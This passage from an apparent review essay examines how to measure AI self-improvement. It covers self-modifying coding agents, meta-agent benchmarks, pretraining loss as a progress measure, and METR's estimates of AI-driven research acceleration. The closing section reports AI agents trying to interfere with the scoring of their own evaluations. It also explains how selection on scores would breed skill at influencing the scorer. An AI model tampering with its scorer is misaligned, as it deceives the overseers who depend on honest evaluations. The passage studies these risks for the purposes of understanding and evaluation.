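Later systems let agents change parts of the process that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the work on self-improving coding agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which extends its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a problem. A test of this agent therefore includes its rewriting, as the Υ of program A did.

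Other researchers have more directly tested the ability to build agents. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) has a coding agent develop another agent and scores the builder by how well the new agent performs. This is close to the program-writing environment that Υ weights so lightly, and to a measurement of G′. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built agents, and none fully did so on SWE-bench or on a set of science questions. *CATArena* (2025) has agents revise their programs over several rounds of a tournament. It reports the quality of an agent's first program separately from its potential to improve, because an agent that starts well may not improve in later rounds.

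A gain can also look different when testers repeat the test. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) ran 16 evolved agents and their starting versions eight times each on the same tasks, and measured both reliability (how consistently an agent succeeds) and coverage (how many of the tasks it can complete). Eight agents improved on both measures, three got worse on both, four improved on one but got worse on the other, and one became more reliable with the same coverage. Whether those four count as having improved themselves depends on which measure one considers more important.

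### What a laboratory's models can predict

An AI company is also a self-improving system in Ord's broad sense, because its staff use its models and hardware to build the next models. Nobody can freeze a company and restart it in a sandbox, so the public evidence is mostly about the models it produces.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common measure of this progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Language models first go through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pachocki argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence from this stage. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity or, equivalently, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

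Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated. For each token, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these numbers. If a model gave a probability of 1/2 to one token and 1/4 to the next, the numbers are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

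OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluation organization METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

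Loss separates a system from its world more completely than Υ does. A model that predicts a fixed text takes no actions, and its predictions cannot change what comes next. Loss therefore leaves out most of what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write working programs. Kaplan (2026) makes this point about basing safety limits on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's own loss record. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

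The omission can hide years of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measures the effect in models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall.

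The sudden change of slope also has several possible explanations. Ord suspects it may be a measurement artifact. The blog doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used a small sample of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) accepts the change but thinks ordinary human research could explain it. On this view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated ideas at once. The loss record does not show whether this is right, because it contains no information about who or what did the research.

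### How much of the progress comes from AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses data from inside the company. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With some uncertainty, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

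If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, that contribution amounts to more than a quarter of current progress, but not necessarily a majority. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 12 per cent at the bottom of the range, where the rate rose by only 30 per cent, and a third at the top. Outsiders can't check the attribution closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

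Even doubling the rate of AI progress would require AI to help researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If algorithms supplied 60 per cent of the old rate and hardware kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times for algorithms becomes 4 to 9 times for labour. Because good ideas get harder to find, she guesses that the current figure may be about 10, which is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

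This calculation shows why one number for a whole laboratory is a poor measure of the recursive step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. A strong stage can speed up progress for a while before a weak one stalls it. Davidson thinks AI now supplies much more labour than he had expected, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back the second stage. He raises his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

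The acceleration may also have a simpler cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so the company may simply have adopted the same training method later. Each company sped up only once, whereas a compounding loop might have produced a second acceleration at OpenAI. If this explanation is right and AI supplied little of the extra labour, research effort must have become more productive, which strengthens the third of Davidson's stages instead of the first.

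### When the agent can reach the scorer

All these measures assume that a system cannot tamper with its scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found AI agents trying to interfere with the scoring of their own evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. The formula for Υ rules out such interference, but in a real evaluation the scorer is another program in the same world as the agent. A search that favors parents with high scores, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would then favor skill at influencing the scorer as well as skill at writing code, and descendants would inherit both.
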